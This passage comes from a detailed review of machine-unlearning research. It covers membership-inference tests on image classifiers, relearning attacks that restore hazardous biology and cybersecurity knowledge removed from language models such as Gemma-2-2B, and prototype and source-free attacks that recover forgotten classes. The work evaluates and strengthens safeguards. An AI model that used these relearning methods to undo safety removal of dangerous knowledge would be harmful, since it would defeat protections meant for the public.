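3. For one picture, collect the probability $p$ of the correct label from the models that unlearned it, and separately from the models that never saw it. Convert each to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the values roughly bell-shaped, and fit a normal curve to each group.
4. Put the picture to the real model and see which of the two curves makes its answer more likely.

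Suppose that models that never saw a certain photograph of a dog have a mean $\phi$ of 2 (a probability of 0.88) with a standard deviation of 1, while models that unlearned it have a mean of 0 (a probability of 0.50) with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model being tested gives "dog" a probability of 0.60, its $\phi$ is 0.41, which is about five times as likely for a model that unlearned the photograph as for one that never saw it. A model that never saw a blurred photograph might normally give the correct label 0.60, but a single threshold would treat both photographs alike.

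The attack takes a lot of computation. Kurmanji and colleagues trained 256 shadow models and ran each unlearning method 10,000 times on every one, always forgetting 200 pictures from one class of CIFAR-10. They focused mainly on how many forgotten pictures the attacker could identify with very few false positives, because an attacker who is nearly certain about a few people can do more harm than one who is slightly better than chance about everybody. SCRUB with rewinding resisted the attack best.

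To save computation, however, they did not rewind in this experiment. They kept only the SCRUB runs that ended with a forget error within 0.1 of the validation error. This excludes the runs in which SCRUB missed its target, so the result may make the method look better than it is.

Two of SCRUB's four authors later contributed to a more critical study, *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). It compared attacks that use one rule for every example with attacks tailored to each example, on a ResNet-18 and on Google's language model PaLM 2. The tailored attacks were much stronger and easily distinguished many unlearned models from retrained ones. Hayes and colleagues concluded that the usual attacks had given unlearning researchers a false sense of privacy. An attack's failure is little evidence that an unlearning method works if much stronger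 attacks are possible.

Hayes and colleagues also found that a method forgets different examples at different rates. Some were still recognisable when training stopped, and others had become easier to detect than before. This is a problem for SCRUB's rewind, which chooses one checkpoint from the average error on the whole forget set. The average can match the target even when the errors on many individual pictures are above or below it. They tried a simple way of choosing a stopping point for each example, but it did not help.

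People who never asked for deletion can lose privacy too. Under two leading methods, including the one by Kurmanji and colleagues, membership in the training set became easier to infer for more than half of the retained examples. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that several standard attacks on retained data do slightly better against the unlearned model than against the original. An attack that compares the two models' confidence did better than all of them. Anyone who saved a public model's answers before its owner updated it could try this last attack.

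### Later membership tests

The tailored attack, now usually called U-LiRA, has become a standard test. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls it the strongest attack of its kind to date and uses 128 shadow models, half as many as Kurmanji and colleagues used. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) includes SCRUB among its ten comparison methods and treats the retrained model's attack score as the target, rather than the lowest possible score.

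Researchers use the word "attack" both for tests of an unlearning method and for demonstrations of a privacy risk. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that someone evaluating a method hopes the attack will fail, while someone demonstrating a risk hopes it will succeed, usually with less access to the model. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) measures the two separately. To test whether unlearning worked, it compares models that unlearned an example with models that never trained on it. To measure the privacy risk, it compares the models that unlearned the example with models that never trained on it but have unlearned something else. A real attacker has to make this second comparison, because unlearning may shift a model's answers about every picture, including pictures that were never in the training data.

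Most experiments test a model once, at the end of unlearning. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues, 2025) instead attacked SCRUB after each of 30 epochs. It used a small, a medium and a large network for each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, a set of face photographs, shopping records and hospital records. The forget set was a fifth of the training data, and the goal was an attack accuracy of 50%.

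With a small network on CIFAR-10, attack accuracy on the forget set stayed near 83% for 20 epochs and then dropped to about 55%. On the shopping records it fell to 50% at once and later rose to 54%, so a developer who tested only the final model would have missed the best stopping point. With the large networks, the attack remained strong on all four datasets. Its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 86% to 79% on the faces, and hardly changed on the shopping records. On the hospital records it rose slightly, then returned to about its starting level.

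Tsiolakis and colleagues describe SCRUB as a balanced defence with little effect on the retained data, but it looks weak in their results for the large networks. They deliberately overfitted the networks, which makes membership easier to detect, so the absolute figures are probably higher than for a well-trained model. However, they trained the attack to recognise training data using five ordinary shadow models, so it might miss a picture that stands out because the model has forgotten it too thoroughly.

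### The right label in second place

A model can get a forgotten picture wrong and still have the correct label close behind its first choice. Shi and colleagues look for such cases with conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer:

1. Take 2,000 pictures that played no part in training or unlearning.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the model gives the true label from 1. A high score means the model found the true label implausible.
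3. Find the threshold $\hat q$ that 95% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a forgotten picture $x$, collect every label $y$ that scores below the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) < \hat q\,\}$$

If the threshold is 0.88, any label with a probability above 0.12 is in the set. A model that gives a forgotten picture of a cat probabilities of 0.70 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.05 for "deer" misclassifies it, but "cat" is still in the set. Shi and colleagues call this fake forgetting. The table shows their results for the 5,000 forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures.

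| Model | Pictures misclassified | Of these, true label still in the set | Share of the whole forget set with the true label in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 431 | 132 | 94.1% |
| Bad Teacher | 40 | 4 | 99.1% |
| SCRUB | 170 | 117 | 98.4% |

About two thirds of SCRUB's apparent successes were near misses. Bad Teacher still classified 4,960 of the 5,000 pictures correctly, so it had very few successes. That is why it seems to do far better, with near misses making up only one in ten of them.

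The last column is more informative, though a low figure there is not automatically good. Step 3 sets the threshold so that the set contains the true label for about 95% of unseen pictures. The forgotten pictures are unseen for the retrained model, so its figure should be close to 95%, and it is. "Fake forgetting" is therefore a misleading name for finding the true label in the set, since this is expected even after perfect deletion. The evidence against Bad Teacher and SCRUB is that their figures are higher than the retrained model's, as they would be if the models still retained information about these pictures. Shi and colleagues say they do not accuse the retrained model of fake forgetting. For privacy, they recommend measuring the gap from the retrained model, and they treat lower figures as better only for removing biases.

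Their summary score, the conformal ratio, divides the share in the last column by the average number of labels in a set. A lower ratio is supposed to mean stronger forgetting, but general uncertainty also lowers it. On Tiny ImageNet, Bad Teacher scored 0.18 and the retrained model 0.50, even though Bad Teacher's sets included the true label more often (97.7% of the time against 94.4%). Its ratio was lower only because its sets held 5.5 labels on average, against 1.9 for the retrained model. Its sets were nearly as long for ordinary test pictures, so the student had become less certain about pictures in general.

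### Equal outputs from different networks

Outputs are the right thing to test for a privacy request when outsiders can only query the model. If no possible attack on the answers could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one, querying the model could not reveal whose records the owner had deleted. However, no experiment can try every attack, and a failed attack rules out only the differences it was able to detect.

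When the goal is to remove an ability, even perfect results on these tests would not show whether the ability is gone. The simplified classifier, whose last layer cancels an intact rocket detector, would get the same accuracy, ZRF, LiRA and prediction-set results as a network that has no such detector but gives the same probabilities. *RULER* (2026) reports that a variant of Bad Teacher passed every output-level check, and then examines the network's internal representations.

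## Relearning experiments on language models

A classifier whose last layer cancels an intact rocket detector should relearn to recognize rockets very quickly, because further training only has to undo the cancellation, while a network without the detector has to build one. Lee and colleagues looked for this difference in language models small enough for the team to produce a retrained model for each comparison.

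### Two students with the same outputs

In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues train a model to match the retrained model's predictions, which are the best target output-based unlearning could have. They call this oracle matching.

The experiments use the same two problems as those for Unlearn-and-Distill. In the language version, the 100-million-parameter original model was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the retrained model on only the English. In the arithmetic version, the 300-million-parameter original model was trained for 1,000 updates on one part arithmetic to three parts English text. The arithmetic data consists of equations and short word problems, with numbers up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. The retrained model's data replaces the multiplication and division with more English text.

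Each retrained model then teaches two students. One starts as a copy of the original model and the other with random weights. Both are trained on the same text, including the Korean or the multiplication problems, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities under a KL loss. The divergence from the teacher falls to nearly zero for both students.

The researchers then test relearning by training the two students and the retrained model on the forget data for 500 steps. In the language experiment, this is about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text the original model was trained on. In the arithmetic experiment, it is about 2 million tokens, three quarters of them ordinary English.

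The learning rate strongly affects such a test. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model and one that is too high ruins it, so a method can look robust merely because the experimenter chose a poor rate. Lee and colleagues therefore repeat every attack at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. They measure performance every five steps and report the best result any of the ten runs had reached by then. If one rate works best for the first 20 steps and another works best after 500, the reported curve uses both, which makes the attacker slightly stronger than any single training run.

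The student that started as the original model relearned Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the retrained model learned them, while the student that started with random weights learned them at about the retrained model's speed. The same gap appeared at every learning rate tested.

### Why a better target would not help

The two students were trained on the same text with the same teacher and loss, and ended with nearly the same outputs. They differed in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must come from something in the weights that was not visible in the outputs.

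This result counts against any unlearning method that starts from the original weights and relies on a loss that only compares outputs. Both students would score almost perfectly on such a loss, so it cannot steer training away from the one that relearns quickly. Bad Teacher, SCRUB, UNDIAL and DUET all use losses of this kind. The target in this experiment was the retrained model's own predictions, and the targets those methods use are further from them.

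The experiment shows that a low output loss is not enough, but it does not prove that every method with such a loss must fail. Much longer training or a higher learning rate might move the weights further from their starting values while producing the same outputs. The experiment also measured agreement only on text like the training text, so the students could still differ on unusual prompts.

A second reason for caution is that the student that started as the original model had been through a full pretraining run before distillation, and the other student had not. Part of the first student's head start might come from being better trained in general. A third student, pretrained on English and Finnish and then matched to the same teacher, would help separate the two explanations. If it learned Korean as slowly as the retrained model did, the first student's head start would have to come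 from its earlier training on Korean. The distinction matters little to somebody worried about an attacker, since the ability comes back quickly either way.

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's first author calls oracle matching the core finding and concludes from it that robust unlearning with little compute may be an incoherent goal for today's dense networks. The author reasons that a network's weights support many behaviours at once, so removing one ability would mean reorganising much of what the network has learned, and the compute needed would grow with how much has to change. The argument is plausible but rests mostly on intuition. The author admits having no formal argument that an optimiser must reconnect old structure rather than build something new, and experiments on two small models cannot show that no method will ever work.

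### Distilling an imperfect teacher

A developer who already had a retrained model would not need to unlearn anything. In the second set of experiments, Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the retrained teacher with ones that a developer could make by applying GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the original model. They distilled each of these teachers into a new network, for both Korean and arithmetic, and ran the same 500-step attack on the teacher, its student and the retrained model.

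In all six comparisons, the student relearned more slowly than its unlearned teacher, both in the worst case and on average over learning rates. Some students came close to the retrained model. The weakest result came from the student distilled from the RMU arithmetic model, which had kept too little of its ability to add and too much of its ability to multiply.

Korean text used in distillation did little to help the best of the new students learn the language later. This fits the oracle-matching result, where the randomly initialized student also gained little from Korean text.

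Making a good teacher required careful tuning of the learning rate. With GradDiff in the arithmetic experiment, a learning rate of 0.000007 left accuracy on multiplication and division at 83%. At 0.000008, it fell to 1.5%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction was 81.5%, about six points below the original. At 0.00002, the model solved only 18% of the addition and subtraction problems. The usable range is narrow, but each run lasts only ten updates, so a developer can try many learning rates before running distillation.

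Distillation is the most compute-intensive step of Unlearn-and-Distill. In these experiments it took as many updates as pretraining, so the method saved labelling rather than computation. This is surprising, because companies normally expect distillation to need much less compute than pretraining. The temperature of 1 may have slowed the students' learning. Another possible explanation is that the original models were trained only briefly, which makes any later training look long by comparison. If the second explanation is right, distillation would need less compute relative to pretraining for a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens.

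### What more damage buys

UNDO saves some of this work by discarding only a share $\alpha$ of each old weight. Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, all with MaxEnt teachers, and measured the benefit with a robustness ratio:

$$R = \frac{P_{\mathrm{UNDO}} - P_{\mathrm{unlearned}}}{P_{\mathrm{retrained}} - P_{\mathrm{unlearned}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the forget set after relearning. Suppose the attack raises the unlearned model to 80% on multiplication and division, the retrained model to 50% and the UNDO student to 62%. The ratio is $(62-80)/(50-80) = 0.6$, so UNDO has closed 60% of the gap between the unlearned and retrained models. A ratio of 0 means that the damage and repair added no resistance to relearning, and a ratio of 1 means that the student was as hard to teach as a model that had never learned the subject.

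A student with a ratio of 1 can still learn multiplication. Numbers up to 20 give only 400 possible multiplications, few enough to memorise, and even the retrained model reached about 50% accuracy during the attack. The ratio also depends on how long the attack lasts. Given enough training, all three models would reach the same accuracy and the ratio would be meaningless.

For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, relearning slowed meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. This may be because multiplication shares more with the abilities the student has to recover. Repairing addition also repairs the processing of numerals and equals signs, which multiplication uses too.

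The amount of random noise mattered much less than shrinking the weights. In the language experiment, noise scales of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 generally worked at least as well as the full scale of 1, and noise clearly helped only when $\alpha$ was as low as 0.1.

At an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the repair needed about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language experiment and about 20% in the arithmetic one. Closing roughly half the gap took around 30% of the compute needed for retraining. Lee and colleagues report that, at the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining with 60–80% of the compute.

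That last figure counts training steps, but a distillation step takes more computation than a pretraining step because the teacher also has to process the text. A teacher the same size as the student adds about a third to the computation for each passage. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation and pretraining use the same batch size, so 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the computation. In the language experiment, the published settings give distillation smaller batches (240 passages instead of 400), so the same range of steps would take about 48–64% of the computation. UNDO's strongest setting therefore probably saves computation on Korean and may save very little on arithmetic.

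### SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with three other methods, two of which were designed to resist relearning. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights at which the unlearning loss would stay low even if the weights moved a little, which should make a short attack less effective. The second, RepNoise, combines unlearning with noise in the model's internal representations of the forgotten text. The third method, UNDIAL, distils from adjusted scores but leaves the starting weights undamaged.

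They ran each method at many settings, including eight search radii for SAM and eight combinations of weights for RepNoise, and fixed UNDO's $\alpha$ at 0.6. They then plotted retained ability against forgotten ability before any relearning attack, after 40 steps of relearning, and after 500. Plain GradDiff and MaxEnt offered a good trade-off before the attack but lost it rapidly under attack. SAM and RepNoise also deteriorated considerably under stronger attacks. UNDO had the best trade-off at every attack strength and came close to the retrained model.

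UNDIAL's weaker results suggest that distillation alone does not provide the robustness, but UNDIAL is an imperfect control because its targets differ from those of a MaxEnt teacher. The runs with different values of $\alpha$ are better evidence, since they keep the teacher and the loss the same and change only the amount of damage.

In the language experiment, UNDO used much more compute than GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU. Those three methods ran for a few hundred updates at most, whereas UNDO trained on about a third of the pretraining corpus. A developer with a small budget could not choose UNDO at this setting, and the experiment does not show how SAM or RepNoise would perform with thousands of additional updates. It does show that these particular short edits fail against a determined attacker and that a much longer procedure withstands one.

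### A published model with two billion parameters

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on hazardous knowledge, using Gemma-2-2B and the biology and cybersecurity parts of the WMDP benchmark. They had no retrained model for this experiment, so they could compare UNDO only with other unlearning methods and could not compute a robustness ratio.

The teachers came from MaxEnt and RMU, and $\alpha$ was 0.25. The researchers tried seven kinds of relearning attack, each at several learning rates, and reported the most successful one against each method. RepNoise resisted some attacks but not others, so testing with only one could have made it look much better or much worse.

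UNDO slowed relearning for both teachers and in both subjects, but it also made the model worse in general. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.55 to 0.49, and the average loss over all runs was 4.88 points. When the researchers accounted for this loss, UNDO was among the best methods for biology and competitive for cybersecurity. Other methods offered about the same trade-off, so UNDO did not have the clear lead it had on Korean and arithmetic.

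Greater damage lowered the repaired model's MMLU score further. With an $\alpha$ of 0.35, the model scored 0.37. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, which had worked well in the small experiments, it scored 0.25, the score expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

Lee and colleagues think they trained the student too little. The repair used 300 million tokens, only 0.015% of the number used in Google's pretraining, and the substitute text may have had narrower coverage than the original corpus. They expect a company with its own data and more computing power would not have this problem.

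The explanation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it here by repairing the same damaged model with more data. Such a test looks affordable for a large developer. The existing runs took about seven hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. At the same speed, 20% of the original corpus would take about 9,300 chip-hours, and 35% about 16,300. More data would probably restore more of the general ability. It is less certain to preserve the slower relearning, because a longer repair gives the student more training in which it could rebuild what the two subjects share.

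In the small experiments, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 was enough to help with Korean but much too low for arithmetic. Dangerous biology overlaps heavily with ordinary biology, so it may behave more like multiplication than like a separate language. If it does, a developer would have to damage the model more heavily, and these runs failed to repair damage that strong.

### Relearning scores and general repair

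*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning attacks on several unlearned models and found that the methods that looked best beforehand often allowed the most forgotten knowledge to return. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU had reduced accuracy on the forgotten subject almost to chance, but relearning raised it by 28 points.

Gradient ascent, by contrast, had ruined the same model, leaving its general accuracy at 26%. During relearning, general accuracy rose to 55% and accuracy on the forgotten subject rose by 17 points, probably in large part because the model regained its ability to answer questions at all. Relearning can therefore reveal hidden knowledge in one model and restore general ability in another, and accuracy on the forgotten subject alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

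This matters for UNDO because the method deliberately damages every student. In the small experiments, the 95% target for the repair limits the problem. The Gemma students had lost more general ability, so their relearning curves are harder to interpret. A fair comparison would report both general accuracy and accuracy on the forgotten subject throughout the attack.

The starting point also affects what a recovery score means. A model that falls to 30% accuracy and recovers to 50% has regained more than a model that falls to 45% and recovers to 55%, but an attacker would prefer the second. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* therefore saves a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning and compares methods at checkpoints where accuracy on the forgotten subject is nearly the same. Its own method still recovered less than the baseline in this comparison, so the advantage did not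 come merely from a lower starting score.

### Can an undamaged student become robust?

Later work provides some evidence that robustness may not always require new or damaged weights. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a teacher whose developers rewrote unsafe web pages and added refusals and educational articles during pretraining. The student is an ordinary pretrained model, and training starts from its original weights. The student writes its own responses to safety prompts, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's.

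Shang and colleagues then trained the student on school mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The success rate rose by 5.00 points for the distilled student with 1.7 billion parameters, and by 11.58 points for the same kind of model given conventional safety training. They report that the approach also makes unlearning more robust.

This does not necessarily conflict with oracle matching, where a student that kept its original weights gained little protection from copying an ideal teacher, because the main test here is much milder. Training on mathematics may incidentally erode a habit of refusing, but it does not teach the model anything harmful. Lee and colleagues trained directly on the forgotten subject and chose the learning rate that recovered it best. A student could keep refusing after training on mathematics and still relearn the forgotten subject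 quickly when trained on it directly.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because it trains an edited model on the forgotten subject. Its method adds a term to negative preference optimization (NPO) intended to make the model hard to fine-tune. On Zephyr-7B, the "unlearning effectiveness" of standard NPO, defined as 1 minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, fell from 0.74 to 0.49 after three epochs of relearning. With 60 relearning examples, standard NPO scored 0.37 and the modified version scored 0.64. Guessing would score 0.75, so the modified model had recovered some knowledge, but far less than the standard one.

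So an edit to the original weights can withstand a small attack. But sixty examples are a small fraction of the 8 million tokens in the Korean experiment, and a method that delays relearning at the start may only postpone the recovery. The result does little to weaken Lee and his co-authors' case against editing, which is about the stronger attacker.

### How high a standard is retraining?

The robustness ratio uses a model retrained on filtered data as the best available result. Larger experiments support filtering over editing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. That attack used as many tokens as the entire UNDO repair of Gemma-2-2B, and nobody has shown how well an UNDO student would resist an attack that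 long.

The advantage of filtering over editing varies widely between experiments. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They counted the biology tokens needed to restore the performance of an unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million after removing only the biology articles from the pretraining data, and 92 million after also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science.

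*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested the filtering of medical text on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Filtering out whole documents required only 1.5 times as much relearning as RMU, while removing individual medical tokens required 13 times as much. How demanding a standard "as robust as filtering" is therefore depends on the filter. In the Korean experiment, the filter was effectively perfect because the two languages came from separate collections, so matching retraining there is a stronger result than matching a rough document filter would be.

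Shilov and colleagues also propose an alternative to filtering. During pretraining, they reserve a few of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject and let text labelled as biology update only those. Afterwards they set the reserved parameters to zero. This model also needed 92 million tokens to recover, but training it to the same general ability took about 6% more compute. Unlabelled biology text tends to update the reserved parameters too, so the method tolerates labelling mistakes better than a filter does. The developer has to choose the subject before pretraining, whereas Unlearn-and-Distill can start from a finished model.

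### Beyond the filtered model

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER* that training can make a model more resistant to relearning than filtering alone does. They pretrained models on educational web text, with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

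The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical research text it took to bring each model to the medical loss of a model trained without any filter. In these experiments, RMU starts from the filtered model, so its row shows what RMU adds to filtering.

| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
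| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, relearning took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone, while RMU increased the number by less than half. The advantage of suppression grew with model size. General loss was almost unchanged, but the model became somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject it was meant to keep.

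Glarou and Jaggi also tried using distillation to suppress medical knowledge. In one version, the model copied an early checkpoint of itself on medical text. In another, it copied a 61-million-parameter model trained only on filtered data, which approximates a retrained teacher but takes less compute. They also tested maximum entropy and a target based on uniform probabilities. At 113 million parameters, plain gradient ascent gave the best compromise between resistance and general loss. They suggest that it works because ordinary pretraining already teaches the model what to predict elsewhere, so a detailed target for medical text adds little. The finding applies to suppression during pretraining, not directly to UNDO, which they cite but do not test.

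A model that is 20 times harder to teach than a filtered one has not necessarily lost 20 times as much knowledge. Some of the extra resistance may reflect real removal, because the filtered text still contains some medicine and suppression can counteract what the model learns from it. The rest may come from weights that respond slowly to training on medical text, regardless of how much medical knowledge the model retains. Glarou and Jaggi leave the explanation to future work on the models' internal representations. The protection is also weak in absolute terms, since it was undone by 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining tokens.

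## Looking inside and recovering forgotten classes

Lee and colleagues found that two language models with nearly the same outputs can relearn a lost ability at very different speeds. Neither Chundawat and colleagues nor Kurmanji and colleagues ran such a test on their image classifiers, but other researchers have since done so. Most of these audits change only the network's last layer, which turns the signals it receives (the *features*) into a score for each class. If a changed last layer can recognise the forgotten class, the features still distinguish that class's pictures from the others.

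### Training a new last layer

The simplest audit of this kind is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the inner layers, trains a new last layer on labelled pictures of every class, including the forgotten one, and counts how many test pictures of that class the network gets right. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) applies this probe to SCRUB in several settings. The unlearned models recognised at most 5.5% of the forgotten class, while the probes recognised 56% to 78%. Assigning each picture to the class whose average features were closest to its own recovered 48% to 72%.

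*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found the same pattern for other methods on CIFAR-10. After amnesiac learning, which trains on random labels, the network recognised no images from the forgotten class, but a linear probe recognised 75% of them. SCRUB did best on this test, although its forgetting weakened with larger datasets and models.

A probe result is hard to interpret by itself because the new layer learns from many real examples of the forgotten class. A network trained without any pictures of trucks has still learned about wheels and windscreens from cars, and a new last layer can combine those features to recognise trucks. The result could therefore reflect ordinary generalisation rather than a trace of the forgotten pictures. A fairer test gives the network less help and puts a retrained network through the same procedure.

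### Restoring a class from five pictures

The prototype attack of Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, needs only a few examples and no training. It changes one row of the last layer, the weights that compute the forgotten class's score:

1. Run a few real pictures of the class through the inner layers and average their features. This average is the prototype, $p$.
2. Compute new weights $2p$ and a new bias $-\|p\|^2$ for the class.
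3. Blend these with the old weights and bias, choosing the mix so that accuracy on the other classes hardly falls.

The new weights measure how close a picture's features $\phi$ are to the prototype. The squared distance between them is

$$\|\phi - p\|^2 = \|\phi\|^2 - 2\phi^\top p + \|p\|^2$$

The term $\|\phi\|^2$ is the same for every class, so a smaller distance means a higher $2\phi^\top p - \|p\|^2$, which is the score that the new weights and bias produce. Another version uses $p/\|p\|$ as the weights, with no bias, and compares directions instead of distances.

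Ha and colleagues report that even one picture can be enough to restore a forgotten class, although fine-tuning the network on a few pictures for one epoch had mostly failed to do so. In their example, a face-recognition system has to forget a person. Anybody with the network's weights, including the company that ran the unlearning, could collect a few photographs from social media and restore recognition of that person.

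### An audit that uses no pictures

The Source-Free Relearning Audit of Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, builds its training data from random numbers. The auditor needs the unlearned network's weights and has to know which class it forgot. For a ResNet-18 that has forgotten one CIFAR-10 class, the procedure is:

1. Draw artificial feature vectors, each a list of 512 random numbers from a normal distribution, and feed them straight into the last layer.
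2. Continue until the last layer has assigned 500,000 vectors to each of the nine retained classes.
3. For each retained class, keep the 500 vectors with the highest confidence under their assigned label. Take the 500 with the lowest confidence and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Freeze the inner layers and train the last layer on these 9,000 vectors.
5. Test the network on real pictures.

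The confident vectors help the last layer keep recognising the other classes. The uncertain ones lie near the borders between classes, and the procedure works if training on them also raises the forgotten class's score for real pictures of it. Bad Teacher gives some reason to expect this, because it trains the student to guess evenly on the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the student's average confidence was 0.26 for forgotten pictures that it assigned to other classes, compared with 0.96 for retained pictures that it classified correctly.

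The artificial vectors don't have to resemble real features. Consider the forgotten class's lead over a retained class $j$ on real pictures of the forgotten class. Dehghani and colleagues show that one training step on the relabelled vectors changes this lead, on average, by

$$\eta\,(\mu_S^\top \mu_F + r_j)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu_S$ is the average relabelled vector, $\mu_F$ is the average feature vector of real forgotten pictures, and $r_j$ is a correction term. If the correction is small, the lead grows whenever the two averages point in broadly the same direction. This describes only the first step and leaves out the effect of the confident vectors, and it predicts the final outcome poorly. For Bad Teacher, $\mu_S^\top \mu_F$ was slightly negative for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, yet the audit recovered nearly everything.

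The table gives the percentage of test pictures from the forgotten class that a ResNet-18 recognised after each attack, averaged over ten choices of class. Before the attacks, no average was above 3.4%. The prototype attack used five real pictures.

| Model | CIFAR-10: prototype | CIFAR-10: source-free | CIFAR-100: prototype | CIFAR-100: source-free | Tiny ImageNet: prototype | Tiny ImageNet: source-free |
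|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10.5 | 32.7 | 39.6 | 46.7 | 4.2 | 39.4 |
| SCRUB | 1.4 | 33.2 | 47.2 | 75.0 | 59.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 70.9 | 96.2 | 88.3 | 97.1 | 86.2 | 44.2 |
| DELETE | 75.9 | 95.2 | 55.0 | 61.4 | 48.4 | 33.8 |

### What the retrained network shows

After the source-free audit, even the retrained networks recognised a third of the missing class's images on CIFAR-10 and almost half on CIFAR-100, so that much recovery can come from ordinary generalisation.

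On CIFAR-10, this explains SCRUB's whole result. SCRUB's average of 33.2% is almost the same as the retrained network's 32.7%, and it was easier to restore than the retrained network for five of the ten classes and harder for the other five. The same explanation cannot account for Bad Teacher's 96.2%. On CIFAR-100, both methods exceed the retrained network, SCRUB by 28 points and Bad Teacher by 50.

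Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery and damage in a relearning score. Write $A_f$ for accuracy on the forgotten class and $A_r$ for accuracy on the retained classes, each as a number from 0 to 1:

$$R_f = \max(0,\ A_f^{\text{after}} - A_f^{\text{before}}), \qquad R_r = 1 - \max(0,\ A_r^{\text{before}} - A_r^{\text{after}})$$

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{2R_f R_r}{R_f + R_r}$$

For SCRUB's CIFAR-10 averages, $R_f$ is 0.332. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 94.3% to 91.1%, so $R_r$ is 0.968 and the score is 0.49. The retrained network's averages also give 0.49. Restoring only a third of the forgotten class, with no other damage, is enough for a score of about one half. The difference from the retrained network's score for the same class, written $\Delta\mathrm{RS}$, is therefore more informative.

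The main results give the largest $\Delta\mathrm{RS}$ among the ten classes. On CIFAR-10, this is 0.77 for Bad Teacher and 0.12 for SCRUB. The largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive even when a method matches retraining on average, so SCRUB's 0.12 is not evidence of a trace.

The relearning score is also a poor measure of false alarms, where the model assigns pictures from other classes to the restored class. On CIFAR-100, the source-free audit lowered Bad Teacher's accuracy on the retained classes from 79.8% to 73.7%, or about 600 more errors on 9,900 test pictures. If the model assigned most of those misclassified pictures to the restored class, they would far outnumber the 97 it correctly recognised there, yet $R_r$ would still be 0.94.

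The prototype attack on CIFAR-10 gives cleaner evidence against Bad Teacher. In the Bad Teacher network, it restored 709 of every 1,000 forgotten test pictures and added only about ten errors among the 9,000 retained ones. The same attack restored 105 of every 1,000 in the retrained network.

### Larger networks and harder cases

Bad Teacher has the same weakness on a vision transformer as on ResNet-18. The source-free audit restored 97.2% of the transformer's forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 90.6% of its forgotten CIFAR-100 class, compared with 12.4% and 23.3% for retrained transformers and 7.1% and 41.2% for SCRUB.

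The results for Tiny ImageNet are harder to interpret. With ResNet-18, the source-free audit restored only slightly more of the class for Bad Teacher than for the retrained network, while the prototype attack restored 86.2% for Bad Teacher and 4.2% for the retrained network. With the vision transformer, both attacks restored 84.6% for the retrained network, more than either did for SCRUB. The transformer had probably been pretrained on a large image dataset that contained the same classes, in which case even the retrained network had been trained on images of them.

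That would make it a poor control when the goal is to remove an ability. Ha and colleagues also call retraining a limited standard for forgetting a whole class. An owner who wants to remove an ability has to care about the 84.6% wherever it comes from.

The source-free audit can also miss forgotten classes that the prototype attack recovers. When SCRUB was used to forget two CIFAR-10 classes at once, the source-free audit restored 0% of them, while the prototype attack restored 31.3%, compared with 2.8% for the retrained network. The artificial vectors don't divide naturally into the two forgotten classes, so the audit has to split them by the network's remaining scores. Dehghani and colleagues describe this version as fragile.

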